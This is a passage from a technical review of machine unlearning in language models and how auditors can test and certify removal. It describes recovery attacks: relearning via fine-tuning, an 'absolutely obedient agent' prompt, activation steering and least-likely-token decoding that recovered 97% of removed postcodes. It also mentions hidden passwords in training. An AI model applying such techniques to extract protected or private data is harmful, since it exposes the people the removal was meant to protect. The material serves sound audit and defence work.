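| Retrained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, texts | Layered RMU, texts |
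|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

At least part of the knowledge of A that the layered model did not recover when retrained on questions from C was still in its weights. Accuracy on A was 26% after that retraining, and an evaluator who saw only this result could easily conclude that A was gone. Accuracy reached 36% after retraining on texts from C and 44% after retraining on texts from B. The layers gave little or no protection in the other direction, and C came back more fully than under plain RMU.

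Deeb and Roger had recovered the most knowledge by training on multiple-choice questions, so questions seemed to be the strongest form of the test. Qian and colleagues report that they noticed the advantage of training on texts only because layering had weakened the attack with questions. Texts made much less difference for another unlearning method, SimNPO. The best attack depends on the defence, and evaluators may not discover that their test is weak until it recovers little knowledge from a model.

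The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the facts. Qian and colleagues retrained on whole groups. Deeb and Roger split their facts at random, and a random split would put some facts from A, B and C into the training set, which should disable all three inhibitors. Layering would probably do little against that test. It might still help against a real attacker whose knowledge fell in the last group, but Qian and colleagues didn't test retraining on unrelated material. They also note that more groups make the method harder to tune and increase the computation it needs.

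Later work tests a wider range of attacks. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested unlearned TOFU models against attacks that varied in learning rate, training algorithm, data and length of training. A model could look robust when the attacker trained only on retained data, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had the forget set. Some of that content must have come from the attacker's own data, so its return doesn't prove that it had survived in the model. The paper's preferred method allowed the least recovery of any unlearning method in all eight attack variants counted as effective, which is better evidence than one attack would give. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that most methods fail because they mainly change the dominant directions in a model's internal activity. Relearning easily reverses those changes, while changes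 in the minor directions largely survive. The paper's own method adds changes in the minor directions, which could make unlearning last longer, but a change can survive relearning without having destroyed the knowledge.

### When recovery becomes cheaper

The lowest known cost of recovery can only fall, because a new attack that fails doesn't change it and one that succeeds may reduce it. It also falls as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody finds a better method. If an attack costs $100,000 today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same attack will cost about $3,000 in ten years. Some attacks already cost far less, such as the $50 attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

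Better training methods can change the recovery-cost ratio, but cheaper hardware can't, because it lowers the cost of training by the same factor for the unlearned model and the never-trained reference. Take the resistant model from the Halvick example, which needs 4,800 steps where the untaught model needs 5,000, a ratio of 0.96. If it has lost the facts, a better training method should help the untaught model about as much, and the ratio should stay near 1. But if the facts are only well hidden, someone may find a method that brings them out in 20 steps and does nothing for the untaught model. The ratio would then drop to 0.004, even though the resistant model starts with the same weights as in the first test.

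Calling knowledge "removed" because its recovery cost is high is therefore partly a prediction about methods that people haven't yet invented. The past few years give little reason for confidence in that prediction, since fairly ordinary changes in how someone trains the model have repeatedly defeated defences. A company that hosts its model can repeat the test every year and withdraw the model if the cost falls too far. For published weights, the prediction has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy and the knowledge still matters, which may be a few years for a trade secret and a lifetime for a medical record.

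The cost of teaching the untaught model can also fall, for example if someone publishes a clear textbook on a dangerous subject or if general models become able to work out the missing steps. The ratio may then stay close to 1, and the developer's claim of removal may still be correct, but the removal no longer protects anyone.

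## What an audit should test and what it should certify

No test can show that nobody will ever recover a fact from a model, so an auditor has to certify something narrower. What they can certify depends on what they compared the model with, what access they had and how hard they tried to recover the fact.

### Comparing the inside of the model

An evaluator who has the weights can compare a model's internal activity with that of models retrained without the forget set. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, did this for image classifiers that had to forget one category of pictures. They first retrained ten networks without that category, using different random seeds, to see how much the retrained networks differ from one another.

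Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For every pair of pictures, they compute how similar a network's internal responses to the two pictures are, which gives a table of numbers. If *K* and *L* are the tables for two networks, then

CKA = Σ *K_ij* · *L_ij* / √(Σ *K_ij*² · Σ *L_ij*²).

The CKA score is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. On pictures from the forgotten category, the retrained networks averaged 0.80 against one another. A network treated with the unlearning method SCRUB had outputs much like theirs, getting none of the forgotten pictures right and 99% of the others, but its CKA with them was only 0.52.

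Yong and colleagues used six such measures and resampled their ten networks 10,000 times to find the normal range for each. The verdict on a measure is "detected" if the model falls outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, "no signature" if it does so in 5% or less, and "inconclusive" in between. An eleventh retrained network, held out as a check, got "no signature" on five measures and "inconclusive" on the sixth. All seven unlearning methods got "detected" on at least four.

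Yong and colleagues stress that "no signature" doesn't certify forgetting. "Detected" also shows only a difference from retraining, which isn't necessarily leftover knowledge. For example, a network could stretch some of its internal features and undo the stretch in its final layer, which would lower its CKA without changing any of its answers. Their relearning experiment suggests that the size of the difference predicts recovery poorly. They fine-tuned networks on five forgotten pictures from one category and counted the passes needed to recognise 90% of new pictures from the same category.

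| Network | CKA on forgotten pictures | Passes needed | Accuracy on other categories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3) | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | Never reached 90% (0 of 3) | – |

Amnesiac was the least like the retrained networks and never recovered, while POUR-D was the most like them and recovered sooner than SSD. SCRUB's fast recovery may not be real, because its network gets everything else wrong and has probably just started to put every picture in the forgotten category.

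### Abilities that outlast the examples

Yoon and colleagues want evaluators to look for "derived capabilities", which are skills that a model gained from the forget set and can use on other problems. Their example is a company that trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. After unlearning, the model might refuse to reproduce the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. To find out, an evaluator has to give it new problems and compare its score with that of a model trained without the solutions. If the two models do equally well, the skill didn't depend on the forget set.

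They ask for the same comparison in recovery tests. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, trains both models on the same forget-set examples, on the same schedule, and compares how their scores change. Because the training includes the answers, this measures only how fast each model relearns.

When retraining a large model without the data is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues say the evaluator should use the best substitute and state what it does and doesn't approximate. The substitute could be the last version of the model saved before the data was added, a smaller model retrained without the data, or a repeat of fine-tuning alone, if the data entered at that stage. The earlier version also lacks everything else the model learned later, and a smaller model may be unable to infer things that a large one can. If no substitute is good enough,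 they say, the developer should make a different claim, such as that the model doesn't disclose the information.

### Which claim each test supports

| Evidence | What it supports for closed weights | What it supports for released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to new questions match the reference's | A limit on how often people who ask similar questions will see the knowledge | The same limit, until someone fine-tunes the model |
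| Internal activity is within the range of retrained models | No difference from retraining on these measures | The same, with no limit on recovery |
| Derived abilities match the reference's | Users gain no advantage from the forget set on the tested tasks | The same, until someone fine-tunes the model |
| Recovery attempts do no better than on the reference | No recovery found by a customer with a fine-tuning service, or by a thief, using these methods | No recovery found by anyone, using these methods and this budget |

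Some developers claim that their unlearning procedure meets a formal guarantee with a stated ε. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such claims by running the procedure many times. In each run, they train on a random half of some candidate batches of data and then unlearn that half, while the other half is never used in training. They then use the final model to guess which batches were unlearned. If unlearning were perfect, about half of the guesses would be right. If reliably more than half are right, the excess gives a lower limit on ε. This limit was very small for methods with mathematical proofs, but often above 50 for methods without them, such as gradient ascent. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10²¹, so it guarantees nothing useful. The test can show that a claimed ε is too low but cannot prove that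 it is correct, and every round of guesses needs a new training run.

### Thresholds that an honest model can pass

An auditor also has to decide how close to the reference a model must be. Yang and Yeung began with fixed limits. A model had to pass their screen for leftover knowledge, and its loss on the facts it was meant to keep could be at most 0.5 nats. They also retaught it the forgotten facts and required the result to be within 0.5 nats of the model before unlearning.

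The never-trained reference passed all the same checks in only 1 of 45 cases because the limits were too strict. Even the original model, which had just been trained on the facts to keep, had a median loss of 1.20 nats on them and failed that check in 41 cases. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed every check, and anyone who had tested only those models would have blamed the unlearning methods.

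Yang and Yeung therefore replaced the fixed limits with limits based on the reference. For one case in each model family, they retrained the reference three times and measured how much its loss on individual facts varied. They set the tolerance at the gap that 90% of these differences stayed within, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats depending on the family. A model passes if it clears the screen, its loss on the forgotten facts is within the tolerance of the reference's, and neither of its other two scores is worse than normal by more than the tolerance. By these criteria, 38 of the 820 models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases.

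This is fairer, but noisier retraining makes the test easier to pass. Of the 38 models, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the tolerance of 2.92 nats. Only four models pass if every family gets the smallest tolerance. A tolerance of 2.92 nats lets a model make the right answer about 18 times as likely as the reference does. Yang and Yeung treated a slightly smaller average gap, 2.82 nats, as clear evidence of retained knowledge. An auditor should probably also set a maximum tolerance, based on how much leakage would matter, and decline to certify a model when retraining noise exceeds it.

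The new certificate also lacks a relearning test, because Yang and Yeung hadn't stored the data for one. They present the certificate as a way to choose among models whose developers didn't know the test, and don't claim that it guarantees deletion.

### When the answer has to be "uncertified"

Without a reference model, an auditor needs another way to estimate how a model that never learned the facts would score. Yang and Yeung use comparison facts of the same kind that no model has seen. This works if the forgotten facts are equally hard to guess, but on TOFU they were easier. The reference model's loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten facts, because it could infer much of the answers from the style of the rest of the data, and about 8 nats on the comparison facts. The screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, and it would also have rejected a perfectly unlearned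 model.

Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, no better rule can fix this. Suppose two auditors see the same measurements. In one case, the developer kept the article about Halvick's walk along the harbour, so a retrained model would infer Valparaíso. In the other, no such article existed. The two cases need different thresholds, but any rule that uses only those measurements gives both auditors the same threshold.

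An auditor can at least find out when this is likely to happen. Yang and Yeung estimate

headroom = (base model's loss on the fact, given the supporting evidence in the prompt) − (trained model's loss on the fact).

If the evidence alone lowers the base model's loss to roughly that of the trained model, a retrained model could probably infer the fact as well. In a controlled experiment, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

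An audit can also be too small to fail anyone. The screen puts the forgotten facts and the comparison facts in order, according to how much easier or harder each has become for the model. With four of each, the number of ways to choose which four of the eight places the forgotten facts occupy is

(8 · 7 · 6 · 5) / (4 · 3 · 2 · 1) = 70.

If nothing is left of the forgotten facts, all 70 possible placements are equally likely. The most suspicious result, with the forgotten facts in the four easiest places, has a probability of 1/70, or about 0.014, which is low enough to reject a single model at the usual 0.05 threshold. But Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 models at a time. With 20 models, the first rejection needs a probability of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to limit false alarms. Because 1/70 is above that limit, no model can fail the test, even if it recites all four facts.

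More comparison facts solve the problem. Using 16 of them gives 4,845 arrangements, so the smallest possible probability is about 0.0002, which is low enough to reject a model. Comparison facts are easy to add because nobody has to train a model on them. Yang and Yeung conclude that an auditor must report "uncertified" if they can't find a valid threshold, if their test has no power to reject, or if they find no model good enough. The last of these happened in 30 of Yang and Yeung's 45 cases.

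### Why one recovery method is not enough

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, insurance number and Canadian postcode. They taught these details to a model and then tried to remove some of them. After removal by a form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. Storing the weights with less precision, which had brought back removed knowledge in other studies, recovered little.

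Picking the *least* likely letter or digit at each position then recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. Gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who knew the method could look for them. There are about 17.6 million postcodes of that form, so guessing can't explain the result, and it is convincing even without a reference. The attack also required no change to the weights. A closed service that shows customers the probability of every character might leak in the same way, so an audit should state exactly which outputs the user can see.

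The best method also varies from model to model. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried several on versions of Llama 3 that were supposed to have forgotten 30 real people. A prompt telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised the overlap with the right answers from 0.46 to 0.81 in a version trained to refuse, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.16 in a version treated with gradient ascent. Altering the model's internal activity raised the score to 0.53 in the refusing version and 0.54 in the gradient-ascent version. The paper gives no scores for a never-trained reference, so we can't tell how much of this is retained knowledge. Still, an auditor who used only the prompt would have ranked the two versions differently from one who only altered internal activity.

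### What an auditor learns about other people

Asking a model questions can reveal whose data remains in it. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a company that may have done only part of the unlearning. The auditor follows the rules, but is curious whether a certain person's record is among the data the company kept. Let *α* be the probability that the auditor passes a company that cheated, *α′* the probability that they fail an honest one, and *β* their advantage over guessing about the person's record. For convex models and a large dataset, Tang and colleagues prove that

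*β* ≥ min(*κ*, 1) · (1 − *α* − *α′*) − a small error,

where *κ* is larger if the person's record affects the model in much the same way as the deleted ones. An audit that makes few mistakes must therefore leak something about such people, because questions that are sensitive to the deleted records are also sensitive to similar records that remain.

When the deleted records were at most a tenth of the data, the factor in front was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed person. If the auditor's two error rates add up to 10%, the advantage is at least 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18, which is enough to guess right 59% of the time instead of 50%. Most people were much less exposed, and the leak shrank as the forget set grew. Tang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in small neural networks, where their proof doesn't apply, but they didn't test language models.

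The obvious remedies are all incomplete. If the company adds noise to the answers, the auditor can get around this by asking more questions. Allowing only harmless questions requires knowing which records a question might expose, and the choice of questions reveals those records. Cryptographic proofs of the unlearning can be forged. Tang and colleagues think a sound audit will need several of these protections together, and say nobody has yet designed one.

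The problem matters most for personal data. If the forget set contains published papers on pathogens, few people will mind if an auditor learns which other papers the developer used. For medical records, the auditor should at least keep the answers confidential and publish only the verdict, although this doesn't protect patients from the auditor.

### An assembled standard

No published work contains all of the following requirements. Some are proposals or practices from the literature, and others are inferences from the evidence.

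| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| State the access, data and budget that the claim covers | Inference from recovery costs that changed with the learning rate and the data |
| Compare with a never-trained reference or a named substitute | Proposed by Yoon and colleagues |
| Keep some facts out of the recovery training | Practice of Deeb and Roger |
| Seal the test questions in advance | Practice of Yang and Yeung |
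| Run the test on models known to hold the facts and models known to lack them | Practice of Yang and Yeung |
| Set thresholds from retraining noise | Proposed by Yang and Yeung; the maximum tolerance is an inference |
| Use several recovery methods | Inference from the results of Hu and colleagues, who call for ever stronger auditors |
| Include methods that the developer didn't use in development | Inference from defences that beat only the attacks their designers had trained against |
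| Inspect the training records | Thudi and colleagues argue that only the procedure is auditable; combining records with recovery tests is an inference |
| Allow the verdict "uncertified" | Proposed by Yang and Yeung |
| Give the certificate an expiry date | Inference from the falling cost of recovery |

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tuned an open language model on a client's confidential files, which record who supplies each of 1,000 machine parts. The client has since withdrawn permission, so the company has used an unlearning method on the model and now wants to publish the weights. Knowing one part's supplier doesn't help anyone guess another's.

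1. *The claim.* The client is worried about a rival who already knows some of the suppliers and might spend $1,000 on finding out the rest, at any time in the next ten years. If the price of computing halves every two years, $1,000 will then buy what costs 2⁵ · $1,000 = $32,000 today. The auditor sets the budget at $32,000.
2. *The facts.* The auditor splits the facts at random, with 500 for recovery training, 100 for choosing the most successful attempt and 400 for the final score. The company knows all the facts, since it had to unlearn them, but not the split or the wording of the questions. Before receiving the model, the auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of both, a short code that lets anyone check later that nobody changed them. Each question offers four suppliers, so guessing scores 25%.
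3. *The control models.* The facts entered during fine-tuning, so the company can afford to repeat that stage without the files. It does so five times, which gives five references. The auditor also takes the model from before the unlearning and trains it to hide the facts. This control model is known to hold them.
4. *The recovery attempts.* The company had tested its model with one fine-tuning recipe. The auditor uses other recipes with a wide range of learning rates, fine-tuning on unrelated text, a search for a shift in internal activity, and a reading of the answer probabilities that includes the least likely ones. The auditor also teaches the model an unrelated subject, to check that it can still learn at a normal speed.
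5. *The rule.* A model that knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest should score 25% + 75% · *k*. The client decides in advance that it could tolerate the recovery of 10% of the facts, or 7.5 points.

The training records show the starting weights, the data and the unlearning procedure. They also show that this is the only model the company submitted. A company could forge these records, but they are the most likely place to find signs of a hidden password.

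| Model | Score before recovery | Score after the most successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the facts but hides them | 26% | 84% |
| Five references | 25% on average | 25% on average (23–27%) |
| Unlearned model | 25% | 27% |

The first row shows that the attempts can bring out hidden facts, and the second that they don't create false ones. The unlearned model is 2 points above the references. The standard error of that difference is

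√(0.27 · 0.73 / 400 + 0.25 · 0.75 / (5 · 400)) ≈ 2.4 points,

so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true excess is below 2 + 1.645 · 2.4, or about 6 points. The spread among the five references is no larger than one would expect from 400 questions, so retraining noise adds little. Six points corresponds to 8% of the facts, which is within the client's limit. The certificate could read:

> The auditor had this model's weights and 600 of the 1,000 facts, spent $32,000 on the recovery methods listed below, and found no recovery. These methods could still recover up to 8% of the facts without this test detecting it. The certificate does not cover other methods or recovery by anyone who has a password or other secret from the training. It expires after twelve months.

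If the final score were 35%, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and the auditor would report that recovery had succeeded. If it were 29%, the plausible difference would range from just below zero to about 8 points. The auditor could then neither show recovery nor rule out recovery above the client's limit, and would have to report "uncertified". The auditor would also have to report "uncertified" if the first control model had stayed at 26%, whatever the unlearned model scored, because the recovery attempts would have failed on a model that certainly held the facts.

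Asking the model to write out the supplier's full account number would make the test much more precise. The model can't guess such a number, so if it gave none of 400 correctly, the auditor could rule out recovery of more than about 0.75% of them.

The budget allows for cheaper computing over ten years but not for better methods, so the certificate still expires after one year. A new audit can't undo the release, but it would at least show the client whether a new method had recovered the knowledge, perhaps in time for the client to change its contracts.

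### Cost and access to the weights

Control models make an audit expensive. Running the full search on all seven models in the example would cost 7 · $32,000 = $224,000. The auditor could reduce this by trying only the most successful settings on the five references, which would be fair because the 400 scoring facts were not used to choose those settings. The hiding model would still need the full search to show which methods work, so the audit would cost at least $64,000.

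For knowledge from pre-training, the auditor would not be able to obtain the five references. The auditor can do without them if the facts are independent and hard to guess. For connected knowledge, such as virology, the auditor needs a substitute and should report the removal as "uncertified" if they can't justify one.

Hu and colleagues argue that outside auditors must be able to inspect the model's internals, which seems right for a claim about weights. Before release, auditors can get that access only if the developer grants it or a law or contract requires it. The developer could let the auditor run tests on the developer's machines, so that no copy of the model leaves the building. In return, the auditor should insist on choosing the methods and publishing the verdict even if it is bad. Otherwise, a developer could hire several auditors and show only the certificate it likes.

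The auditor also needs the forget set. For personal data, somebody therefore has to keep a copy of the records that a person asked the company to delete. Hu and colleagues' framework reduces the exposure a little, because the person attempting recovery gets the questions without the answers. Whoever scores the results still needs the answers, and should destroy them afterwards.

### What an auditor with queries alone may say

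An auditor who can only send questions can still refute a claim that knowledge was removed. A single reply containing a fact that nobody could guess or infer shows that the model holds it. If no such reply appears, the auditor may state a limit on how often one would. For example, if 3,000 secret questions drawn at random from a described collection reveal nothing, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 questions from that collection would reveal the fact. The auditor should also name the languages tested and state whether they saw probabilities or only text.

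Auditors without access to the weights cannot certify that the company removed the knowledge or that nobody could recover it from the weights. If the company sells fine-tuning, they can buy it as any customer would and test whether it recovers the knowledge, and their certificate can then cover fine-tuning customers too. The company needs a new audit before publishing the weights, because the old certificate would no longer describe what people can do with the model.
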